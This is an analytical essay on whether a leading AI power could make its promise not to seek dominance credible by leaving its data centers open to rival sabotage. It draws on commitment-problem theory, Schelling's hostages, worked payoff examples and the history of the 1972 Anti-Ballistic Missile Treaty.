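# Leaving AI Data Centers Open to Attack as a Way to Make Promises Credible

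## What it means to leave AI data centers exposed on purpose

The United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and some strategists fear that a country that gets far enough ahead could gain lasting control over the others. That fear makes it hard for a leading state to convince its rivals that it will not use a coming advantage against them, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. It can promise not to, but its rivals know that a state planning to dominate them would make the same promise.

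One proposal is for the country leading in AI to leave its most important data centers, the very large computing sites where companies train their most capable systems, vulnerable to attack by a rival. Suppose the United States leads, and China could knock out the American sites with cyberattacks, saboteurs or missiles. The United States could try to protect itself by burying the sites, defending them or building spares, but under the proposal it deliberately doesn't. If it then made a *bid for dominance*, an attempt to use AI to gain a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist, China could disable the sites before the bid succeeded. Because a bid would probably fail, the United States would have little reason to make one, and its promise not to would be easier to believe.

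The idea has a Cold War model in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union open to each other's missiles by limiting defenses against them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the comparison to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and they favor "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications" around data centers. They mainly want to deter such bids. The further claim that the same exposure could reassure a rival, by making the leader's promises credible, needs a separate argument.

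### Data centers, training runs and weights

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within about 10 kilometers of each other, that share an owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. The largest it knew of in late 2026 was Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, while San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

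By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data center site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin as the biggest planned site, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. All of these are outside estimates, and about one in five is off from the true power figure by more than a factor of 1.4. The same ranking, from early November, put Colossus 2 second, at only 946 megawatts, so any list of the largest sites soon goes out of date.

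A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data, and they adjust the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers, to bring its outputs closer to what the developer wants. Once the run ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can use the model without repeating the run.

More computation has fairly reliably produced better models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its score on standard tests. The chips in a training run also constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together, so developers have built ever larger single sites. A site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, permits and company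 announcements. It sometimes infers their power from the cooling equipment visible from above, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

The work inside a data center is much harder to see than the site itself. A site can run many jobs at once or divide its capacity among customers, so an observer can't tell from its size alone whether a frontier training run is under way. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that rival governments can estimate capacity from orbit but can't tell which algorithms the chips are running. Training also may not always need giant sites. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that AI projects are probably easy to see and to sabotage as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

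Wrecking a data center stops the training run in progress and removes computing capacity, but it does not erase weights that the developer has already copied elsewhere. A rival that can attack exposed data centers can therefore threaten the training of the next model and limit how many copies of existing models the leader can run. The rival loses this leverage if the model that matters already exists and the leader has enough chips in places the rival cannot reach.

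The model that people worry about most is *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about reaching it through an *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. They distinguish this from today's practice of people doing AI research with AI assistance. They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The tenfold figure is a supposition, but the example shows why a lead in AI might widen much faster than a lead in steel production or shipbuilding ever did.

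### Why a promise is not enough

Political scientists call the leader's difficulty a *commitment problem*, meaning that others do not believe a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how this can lead two states into a war that both would rather avoid. Suppose a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, disagree over how to divide something valuable. Each year A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. A would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on.

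In a made-up example, the whole prize is worth 1 a year, each year counts for 0.9 of the one before it, and a war costs B 0.5. Holding the prize forever is then worth 10. If B fights now, it expects half of that minus the cost of the war, or 4.5. If B waits, A can give it at most the entire prize this year, worth 1. From next year, though, A can press its advantage, and it will demand so much that B only just prefers giving in to fighting. That leaves B with 0.05 a year, worth 0.45 in total today. Waiting is worth at most 1.45, so B attacks. A would gladly promise to be generous next year, but it will have no reason to keep its word then.

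Now let A's chances rise to only 55 percent. B can expect to keep 0.4 a year, the value of waiting goes up to 4.6, and a sufficiently generous A can keep the peace. Fearon's general condition is that B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight of next year relative to this one, and c is what the war costs B. A large shift in power makes the left side bigger and a costly war makes the right side bigger. An attack of this sort, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, is a *preventive attack*. The condition also hints at why data centers are a tempting target: covert sabotage costs far less than a war, provided it does not start one.

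In Fearon's model, both sides understand each other perfectly, and B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. B can have this fear without thinking that A is malicious or will invade. A leading AI state therefore cannot solve the problem just by persuading rivals that its present leaders mean well.

Much of the danger comes from how quickly power shifts. If A rises slowly, the two can adjust the division as they go, and B never loses much by waiting another year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of going first, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining strength. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts of that kind "exceedingly rare". AI would have to be an exception, and the possibility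 of an intelligence recursion is the main reason to think it might be one.

People disagree about whether a state that alone possessed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no other country could hold it to earlier agreements. The LessWrong essay puts the chance at more than 50 percent, but this is a personal estimate with little evidence to support it. Fearon, whose theory the essay applies, is much more doubtful. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would have to work the first time with no realistic test, and a defender can add decoys, randomize its movements or smuggle weapons in by other routes. He uses North Korea as an example of how little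 a larger economy helps against a state that can destroy a few cities. If he is right, much of the commitment problem between nuclear powers disappears, and so does much of the need to leave data centers exposed.

Fearon's argument seems strong as far as invasion goes. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralize its deterrent may attack anyway, so the rival still has a reason to want a promise the government can trust.

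In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why a rising state does not give up some of its future strength now. In his model, two states bargain over a territory and also over the resources that decide who would win a war for it. When they can bargain over both, war never happens in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Real states make concessions of this type when they create demilitarized zones or pull troops back from a border, but these do not always work. On July 30, 1914, the French prime minister ordered his troops 10 kilometers back from the German frontier, and the two countries were at war within days.

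Chadefaux's basic model also assumes that military resources have no other use, and he lists problems with this assumption among the reasons such bargains fail in practice. AI chips have many other uses. A state that gave up its data centers would lose the income, research and everyday services that run on them. If the leader instead leaves them exposed, it keeps the sites and everything they produce in peacetime, and gives up only the ability to protect them if a rival decides to act. In the example, exposure is supposed to keep A's future chances closer to 55 percent than to 90.

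### Being exposed, staying exposed and threatening to attack

In deterrence theory, *deterrence by punishment* discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, while *deterrence by denial* does so by making the attack likely to fail. A *second strike* is the ability to retaliate after surviving an enemy's first attack, and nuclear powers protect theirs carefully because the threat of punishment depends on it. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when tension is high.

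Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into denial, punishment and reassurance. For data centers, denial means *hardening*: any measure that makes them harder for a rival state to disable, such as burial, air defense, dispersal, spare capacity or stronger cybersecurity. A state that leaves its data centers exposed gives up most denial and relies on its rival's fear of retaliation and on whatever reassurance the exposure provides.

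AI data centers are vulnerable today, but mostly not because anyone has chosen to keep them that way. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles, and this would be true whatever Washington or Beijing intended. A rival therefore can't infer anything about either government's intentions from the vulnerability.

*Retained vulnerability* is exposure to a rival's attack that a state could reduce but chooses to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues think that hardening a massive data center is extraordinarily expensive and unwise. The more right they are, the less a leader concedes by agreeing not to do it, and the less its rivals should read into the agreement. The concession is real to the extent that hardening is affordable, or will be by the time the lead is large enough to matter. It is also a concession only to a rival state.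 Barnett and Scher note that a standoff of this kind needs security strong enough to stop AI capabilities from spreading to non-state groups, yet weak enough that governments can watch and sabotage each other's projects. Designing security that meets both requirements would be awkward.

The leader decides whether to leave its data centers exposed, and the rival decides whether to threaten them, so either can happen without the other. The proposal does not require anyone to issue threats, but the rival must be able to disable the sites and, in the last resort, willing to do so. Fearon noted a similar point about his own model, in which A cannot commit to keeping its promise. B has a parallel problem, because if it could commit to fighting next year instead of giving way, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. Exposed data centers make fighting next year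 easier and more likely to succeed. But if the leader doubts that its rival would ever attack, it can still bid for dominance while the sites are exposed.

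## How being open to harm can make a promise believable

The idea that a party can gain by making itself easier to hurt comes mostly from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right helps a company because its partners can trust its promises when they can sue it for cheating them. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts.

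In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and deterrence, Schelling (1980) writes that enforcing a promise takes an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether anyone has cheated. Rival governments often have neither, and the only punishment may be what the injured side can inflict itself. One old solution is a *hostage*, something of value that one party leaves in another's power and will lose if it breaks its promise. A king might send his daughter to live at an enemy's court. Gangs that distrust each other might meet in a place so public that neither could massacre the other and get away. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive can commit a crime in front of him, so that each could report the other.

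Hostages don't have to be physically handed over. Schelling imagined every American five-year-old attending kindergarten in Russia, which would make the United States very unlikely to start a nuclear war. He pointed out that missiles make the trip unnecessary, since a country that leaves its children undefended at home puts them just as much at the enemy's mercy. "To eschew defense is, in effect, to make hostages of your entire population," he wrote.

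He also saw why a state might make such a promise without getting one in return. If a nation is known to be close to an irresistible surprise-attack weapon, its enemy may strike in desperation while it still can. The nation would then have reason to renounce the weapon unilaterally, if it could do so convincingly. A country on the verge of a decisive lead in AI would be in much the same position, and leaving its data centers exposed is one possible way to make its promise convincing.

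In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied the idea of hostages to trade between firms. He distinguished credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to get ahead of a rival. He observed that both appear mainly alongside specialized, irreversible investments. AI data centers are specialized and expensive, but leaving them exposed is not an investment. Much of the difficulty with the proposal arises because the leader is only refraining from building defenses and could build them later.

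### Losing the ability or losing the reason

One of two ways to make a promise believable is to remove the ability to break it. In Schelling's example, two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to ruin it so that neither can use it. The AI equivalent would be for the leader to dismantle its data centers, or never build them.

The other way is to keep the ability but change the incentives. In the same essay, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 would like to pay $16,000, so he makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. He can still agree to a price of $17,000, but it would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to believe that he won't go above $16,000. A hostage works similarly. A king whose daughter lives at the enemy's court can still attack with his full army, but he has more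 to lose.

Each country can trust the agreement about the island just by checking that the island is useless, but the king's enemy can't trust his promise without knowing how much he loves his daughter. Schelling thought this was the main drawback of hostages. The king may secretly dislike her, and even if he loves her, he may be unable to prove it.

Retained vulnerability falls between the two. The leader can still begin a bid for dominance at any time, but the bid is less likely to succeed if the rival notices it and decides to act.

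Harming the king's daughter would punish the king without weakening his army, whereas wrecking the data centers would both destroy something the leader values and take away its means of breaking the promise. Because the rival can rely partly on this physical effect, it does not have to judge as accurately how much the leader cares about what it would lose.

### Signals that cost something

A state that means to keep its word also has to distinguish itself from one that is lying. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways leaders can do this. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie their hands* by creating a penalty they will face only if they fail to follow through. A president who makes a public commitment ties his hands, because voters may punish him for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never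 bluff with either type of signal.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilization has two effects at once. A state must pay for it whatever happens, and it raises the state's chance of winning a war. When he included both effects in his model, bluffing became possible.

Leaving data centers exposed is nearly the opposite of mobilizing. It saves the cost of protection at the outset, so it does not work as a sunk cost. It is a form of tying hands, because it lowers the leader's chance of success if it makes a bid. A rival can still learn something about the leader's plans from it, because a state that intends to bid sacrifices much more than one that doesn't. A state with no such plans gives up only its protection against an unprovoked attack.

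That information is useful but goes out of date, since a government that doesn't want to dominate others may be replaced by one that does. The effect on incentives lasts longer because it restrains whoever is in office for as long as the sites stay exposed.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* helps with the question of how much restraint is enough. In one of his models, a declining state faces the same choice as Fearon's state B, to fight now or wait, but war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both states care nearly as much about the future as the present, the declining state prefers to fight when

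Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming increase in the rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the increase has to exceed 25 percentage points. A leader whose chances are about to go from 50 to 90 percent would provoke an attack, while one going from 50 to 70 percent would not. On this reasoning, exposure does not have to cancel the advantage that AI gives the leader. It has to keep the shift in power below the point at which war looks worthwhile to the rival.

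Powell found the same threshold when two states bargain over something that makes its owner stronger, such as territory. Conceding a mountain pass might shift the balance of power all at once, and if the shift is larger than d/(1 − d), the states fight. A leader that ended its exposure to attack gradually might therefore alarm its rival less than one that did so in a single crash program, although the rival would eventually lose just as much.

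### A worked example

None of these authors worked out the case of a data center, so the following example is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. Say that a successful bid for dominance is worth G = 100 to the leader, a bid that the rival sabotages costs it C = 50, and making no bid is worth 0. Sabotage succeeds with probability p. The expected value of a bid is then

(1 − p)G − pC

and the bid pays only if p is below G/(G + C), which here is 2/3.

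Suppose the sites are exposed and p is 0.8. The leader has a 20 percent chance of gaining 100 and an 80 percent chance of losing 50, so a bid is worth −20 and the leader is better off keeping its promise. Now suppose the leader hardens the sites and p falls to 0.3. A bid is then worth +55, so the leader would gain by breaking its promise even though its goals haven't changed.

The example also shows how much the proposal depends on the data centers being both a hostage and a tool. With these numbers, neither the threatened loss nor the lower odds of success would restrain the leader alone, but the two together do. If the data centers were only a hostage, so that the bid would succeed regardless but the rival would certainly destroy the sites in revenge, the leader would gain 100 and lose 50, and it would go ahead. If they were only a tool, so that the leader would lose nothing from a failed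 bid, the bid would be worth +20 on average even with an 80 percent chance of failure, and the leader would still go ahead.

The same numbers show why exposure can serve as a signal. A state that plans to make a bid if it can would gain 55 by hardening. If it stays exposed, it gives up that 55 and gets 0, because it will not attempt a bid worth −20. A state that places no value on dominating others has no use for a bid, so it gives up no such gain by staying exposed. The rival can reasonably conclude that a leader that could harden but keeps declining to is less likely to be planning a bid.

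### Five conditions

The reasoning holds only if the leader could have protected itself, the rival can see that it hasn't, and the leader cannot restore protection quickly. The leader must also stand to lose enough that it would keep its promise, and the rival must spare what is exposed if it does. Each of these conditions is doubtful in some cases.

Exposure that nobody can avoid, as may be true of today's data centers, is no evidence of the leader's intentions. It still affects the leader's incentives, since a bid with p at 0.8 is worth −20 whether or not anyone chose that figure. Schelling mentions reports of a narcotics ring that employed only addicts, which gave the ring a hold over its agents. The agents presumably hadn't become addicts in order to reassure anyone. The hold would last only as long as the addiction, and the ring could not learn from it what an agent would do once he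 was free. Similarly, if today's exposure is unavoidable, a rival learns nothing from it about what the leader will do once a good defense becomes available.

An intermediate case is probably more common, in which the owner could afford some protection but hasn't bothered with it. Private companies own many of the largest American sites, and a company that skips blast walls to save money has not made a promise to Beijing. For the lack of protection to be a signal, the American government would have to decline or forbid protection that was clearly available, and explain why.

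The second condition is visibility, and here the proposal has an advantage over a bare promise not to seek dominance. Schelling noticed that when people cannot observe whether someone has kept a promise, they often bargain over something related that they can observe. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot may pay only if the candidate wins, because he can't see how the voter voted. A bid for dominance is also hard to see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, and that checking on them would mean prying into military and economic secrets. An agreement about tunnels and air defense batteries is easier to check because they are much easier to spot than intentions.

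But a rival that can see one exposed site may still miss a hidden one, or a store of spare chips, and if it can't rule these out it has less reason to feel reassured. The leader also has to know that the rival can reach the sites. This is fairly easy with missiles, because everyone knows roughly what they can do. It is much harder with cyberattacks, because a rival that has secretly broken into a data center's control systems can't prove it without showing the leader which hole to close. A leader that doesn't know about the hole won't take it into account when deciding whether to make a bid.

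Speed matters because the leader weighs the bid against the protection it will have when the rival responds, not necessarily the protection it has today. If it can get from p = 0.8 to p = 0.3 before the rival reacts, the relevant value is +55 and its present exposure hardly restrains it. Schelling made the related point that any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment behind a threat. Engineers can sometimes fix a software flaw in days, while moving a large site underground would presumably take years, so exposure to missiles restrains the leader for longer than exposure to a particular cyberattack. The ruined island is a much stronger commitment than either, because nobody can restore it by changing policy. A state's *breakout time*, the time it needs to escape a restraint once it decides to, is therefore as important as how exposed it is on any given day.

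Schelling used a small game in which a player gains 2 by breaking a commitment. A penalty above 2 makes him keep it. A smaller penalty doesn't change what he does, so by accepting it he would only impose a loss on himself. Exposed data centers must likewise be worth enough to outweigh the gain from breaking a promise, and this is hardest in the case people worry about most. If AI could give a state lasting control over its rivals, a successful bid might be worth far more than 100. If it were worth 1,000 and the loss from failure stayed at 50, the probability of sabotage needed to deter the bid would rise from 67 percent to just over 95 percent. That would be hard to achieve through covert operations against a well-resourced country.

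A larger loss from a failed bid would bring the threshold back down. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 250, it would be 80 percent. The loss could go beyond buildings if a failed bid led to a wider war or to other countries cutting off trade. It could also be smaller than it looks if copies of the model weights survive elsewhere. The rival has to estimate all this from outside, much as the king's enemy had to guess about his daughter. The data centers are easier to value, since anyone can see roughly what they cost, but nobody knows what dominance would be worth to a government that thought it was within reach.

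The last condition is that the rival will spare the sites if the leader keeps its promise. The word "hostage" makes this condition the easiest to overlook. A threat to hurt someone who misbehaves is useless unless it comes with a promise not to hurt him if he behaves. In one of the games in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a player who defies a threat gets 1. If he complies, he gets 4 if the other side has promised to leave him alone and nothing if it hasn't, so without the promise he does better to defy the threat. Schelling compares this to persuading spies to come forward, which takes a promise of immunity as well as the threat of relentless pursuit.

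In the data center example, suppose the rival would wreck the sites with probability 0.8 even if the leader made no bid, and the leader would also lose 50 in that case. Keeping the promise then has an expected value of −40, which is worse than the −20 expected from a bid. Whatever the numbers, if sabotage is equally likely and equally damaging whether or not the leader keeps its promise, a bid is better than restraint because it has some chance of winning.

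A king who held an enemy's daughter hostage usually had no reason to kill her while the peace lasted. A country that is behind in AI does have a reason to damage the leader's data centers even if the leader keeps its promise, because doing so would help it catch up. The leader has to deter such an attack in some other way, most obviously by threatening to retaliate. If the threat fails, the rival can attack the exposed data centers, and the leader will regret not protecting them. The proposal therefore works only if the rival would attack when the leader breaks its promise but not otherwise, and the leader believes this.

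### What the example leaves out

The biggest simplification is that p is a fixed number. It depends on at least three things: whether the rival notices the bid in time, whether it decides to act, and whether the attack works. If these are independent and each has a 90 percent chance, p is about 73 percent, and a bid isn't worthwhile at the original values. If each has an 85 percent chance, p is about 61 percent, and a bid is worthwhile. So modest doubts at each stage can make the leader willing to risk a bid, even if its data centers are wide open to attack.

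Of the three, the rival's decision is the hardest to quantify, because it depends on how the rival expects the leader to respond. Exposure makes an attack easier to carry out, but it doesn't make retaliation less frightening. The probability of an attack therefore depends on a second strategic problem, which has its own risks of miscalculation.

A bid for dominance is also unlikely to be a single visible event. A company might automate a little more of its research each month, with no particular day on which ordinary competition becomes a bid. Schelling warned that if a threat's limit is vague, then when someone approaches it, both sides will want to avoid the painful consequences and will find reasons to decide that nobody has crossed it. He suggested attaching the threat to an overt act that is easy to identify, such as carrying a weapon instead of using one. For data centers, that could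 mean reacting to fortification itself. But a state might fortify for purely defensive reasons and find that its rival had treated the construction as the start of a bid.

Finally, the example assumes that doing nothing is worth 0 to the leader. A government may believe that if it doesn't make a bid, another country will. If it values that outcome at −30, then a bid worth −20 is the better choice even with the sites fully exposed, and p would have to exceed about 87 percent to deter it. Leaving one country's data centers open to attack doesn't reduce this fear, so a state that is mainly afraid of losing the race may need some assurance about its competitors before its own exposure can deter it.

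## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as the model

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles, though neither gave up missile defense altogether. An anti-ballistic missile, or interceptor, shoots down an incoming missile or the warhead it carries. The treaty lasted almost thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Its value as a model for data centers depends on what the two governments gave up and how well they kept their promises.

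### Why a shield can look like a threat

A missile defense cannot hurt anyone by itself, but a country may object to its rival building one because the rival could combine it with an attack. A shield that would fail against a full arsenal might still stop the few missiles the country has left after its rival strikes first.

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, gave the standard definitions in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). An *assured-destruction capability* is the ability to do an attacker unacceptable damage in a second strike. A *first-strike capability* is the ability to eliminate the forces an enemy would retaliate with. McNamara estimated that 400 American weapons of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry if delivered there.

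In this example, 400 warheads must land to deter an attacker, and the other numbers are invented. Countries A and B each have 2,000 warheads, and a first strike by either would destroy 70 percent of the other's. A then builds a shield that can stop 300 warheads.

| | Warheads B can launch | Land on A with no shield | Land on A with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
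| A attacks first and B retaliates | 600 | 600 | 300 |

The shield is almost useless against a surprise attack by B, since 1,700 warheads would destroy A about as thoroughly as 2,000. But it halves B's retaliation to 300 warheads, below the 400 that B's planners thought necessary. Those 300 would still cause the worst disaster in A's history, but A might be more tempted to start a war. A may have built the shield only to save lives, but B can't be sure of that.

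If a fraction *s* of B's *N* warheads survives a first strike and the shield stops *I* of them, then *sN* − *I* land. B can make up the loss by building more warheads. Because only three in ten would survive, B would need about 2,330 warheads to land 400 again and 3,000 to land 600. So 300 interceptors could give B a reason to add 1,000 warheads, and A would then face a larger arsenal than before.

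The shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. With or without it, B can land 1,400 more warheads by firing first than by waiting. Before A built the shield, though, B could wait, because its retaliation would still have been big enough to deter A. Now B can't be confident of that, so it has more reason to fire first if it thinks an attack is coming.

The example leaves out submarines, which are very hard to find and destroy. McNamara counted 656 missile launchers aboard American submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and said that the Soviet Union had no first-strike capability and could not get one in the foreseeable future. A real first strike would have fallen far short of 70 percent. But he also thought that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", and a shield makes that case worse. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shared this worry with people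 who favored arms control. In the 1980s it warned in *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* that much of the American arsenal left after a Soviet first strike could not get through a nationwide Soviet defense.

### From McNamara's speech to the treaty

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow, a system Western officials called Galosh. The Americans assumed that it would spread to the rest of the country. McNamara, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, later called this assumption reasonable "but perhaps incorrect". Congress and the military chiefs wanted an American system in response, and the Army was developing one called Nike-X. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials widely agreed that Nike-X could not fully defend the United States, and McNamara doubted that it would be effective or help deter an attack.

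A missile defense might still have saved many lives. Time's *The ABM* reported that McNamara priced two versions in 1967. The $12.2 billion version might have cut American deaths in an all-out war from as many as 120 million to 40 million, and the $21.7 billion version to 30 million. But these estimates assumed that Soviet forces would stay as they were, and McNamara was certain they wouldn't.

He tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused". By American accounts, Kosygin found it strange to worry about weapons that protect people rather than weapons that kill them.

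McNamara made the same argument in public that September, in the speech that contained his definitions. He warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's forces, including defensive ones, lead the other to build more. According to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967), he predicted that the Soviets would answer a heavy American missile defense by enlarging their offensive forces enough to cancel it. He then announced that the United States would build a lighter one, Sentinel, against China. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, calls the speech "deeply conflicted" in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara had resisted any deployment for years but was by then under heavy pressure from Congress and the military.

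Meanwhile, offense was getting cheaper. Engineers were developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Decoys might not fool an interceptor, but the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* notes that a heavy MIRV attack would certainly have overwhelmed the defenses then feasible. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect American missile silos instead of cities. Safeguard survived in the Senate that August by a single vote.

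The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. The Soviets had by then accepted the idea of limiting defenses, and in 1970 they quickly agreed to an American suggestion that each side defend only its capital. The Nixon administration then changed its mind, since it was already building a Safeguard site in North Dakota and had no site around Washington. The Soviets wanted to limit defenses first and offensive weapons later, but the Americans refused. The two governments eventually signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two sites, and a separate five-year agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The Senate approved the treaty on August 3, 1972, by 88 votes to 2.

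### What the treaty prohibited

In Article I, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to deploy a defense of its whole territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". According to an American summary that accompanies the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each country thus left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

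Article III allowed each country one missile defense site around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, all within 150 kilometers of its center. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota.

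In the example, even if 100 interceptors never missed, 500 of B's 600 surviving warheads would get through, enough to deter A. The limit was clearly low compared with arsenals of thousands of warheads, though the negotiators had not calculated it that way. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, called the permitted defenses "negligible" in *Future Forces and Future Policies* (1973).

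The rest of the treaty mostly dealt with ways a country might get around that limit:

- Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of interceptor systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, any of which could have spread a defense beyond the permitted site. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly.
- Article VI prohibited giving other missiles, such as those meant for shooting down aircraft, the ability to stop ballistic missiles.
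- Under the same article, any new radar for early warning of a missile attack had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. A large radar in the interior could track warheads on their way down and guide interceptors toward them.

The radar rules mattered most for breakout time. A country can make interceptors in secret, but they are little use without large radars, which take years to build and are visible from above. A country that wanted to escape the treaty would therefore have to start with the radars.

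Under Article XII, each country would monitor the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both countries, met to discuss anything that looked suspicious. Monitoring without inspectors was workable because the treaty restricted objects that a satellite could photograph. Research was harder to monitor, and the treaty did not restrict most of it.

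The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either country leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". Six months is short notice for ending a promise about national survival. In practice, the years needed to build radars and interceptors protected the other side far better than the notice did.

### The case against staying exposed

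Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, disliked McNamara's "assured destruction." In a 1969 *New York Times* article, he pointed out that the destruction would be mutual, which made the acronym MAD. *In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) recounts that he accepted that technology and politics might make mutual assured destruction inevitable for a time, but he complained that American officials seemed eager to keep it when they should have been looking for a way out. He thought it wrong to deliberately design a system so that its failure would kill millions of innocent people.

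Two months before the treaty, Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, also questioned whether the Soviets thought as McNamara did. They found no equivalent idea in published Soviet writing on strategy and argued that Soviet behavior did not fit the theory either. When the United States greatly expanded its air defenses in the 1950s, the Soviets did little to improve their bombers in response. The Soviets treated Sentinel as a prudent step, although by the theory's logic a defense of cities should have alarmed them. They began to complain only when Nixon switched to defending silos, which should have reassured them.

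The last example is weaker than it looks. Boylan and colleagues concede that most of the complaints were about the American "military-industrial complex" rather than the system. Whatever the Soviets had published, they signed a treaty in May that sharply limited defenses. Still, a government can want such limits without believing that it benefits from being open to attack, and the two men who signed may have had different reasons.

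Boylan and colleagues also argued that the doctrine relied too much on what losses an enemy would find unbearable. A Soviet leader might accept enormous losses if he expected the United States to cease to exist and his own country to recover. Even a cautious leader could pretend to think this way in a crisis. Outsiders would find it hard to tell what he really believed, and the United States would be at a disadvantage in bargaining with him.

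In January 1973, Fred Iklé, who became head of the American arms control agency that year, published in *Foreign Affairs* the best-known attack on the idea. Krepon's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) reprints the main passages. Iklé's first objection was practical. Winston Churchill had admitted that deterrence does not cover lunatics, or dictators who know they are finished, and Iklé thought strategists had stopped worrying about this gap. He also argued that no one could guarantee against an accident or an unauthorized launch.

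Iklé's second objection was moral. He wrote that the method rested on "the mass killing of hostages", which people had condemned since the Dark Ages, and that phrases like "assured destruction" kept strategists from noticing this. He proposed missile defenses, more accurate weapons that would not have to destroy cities, and giving up plans for immediate retaliation so that there would be time to discover a mistake.

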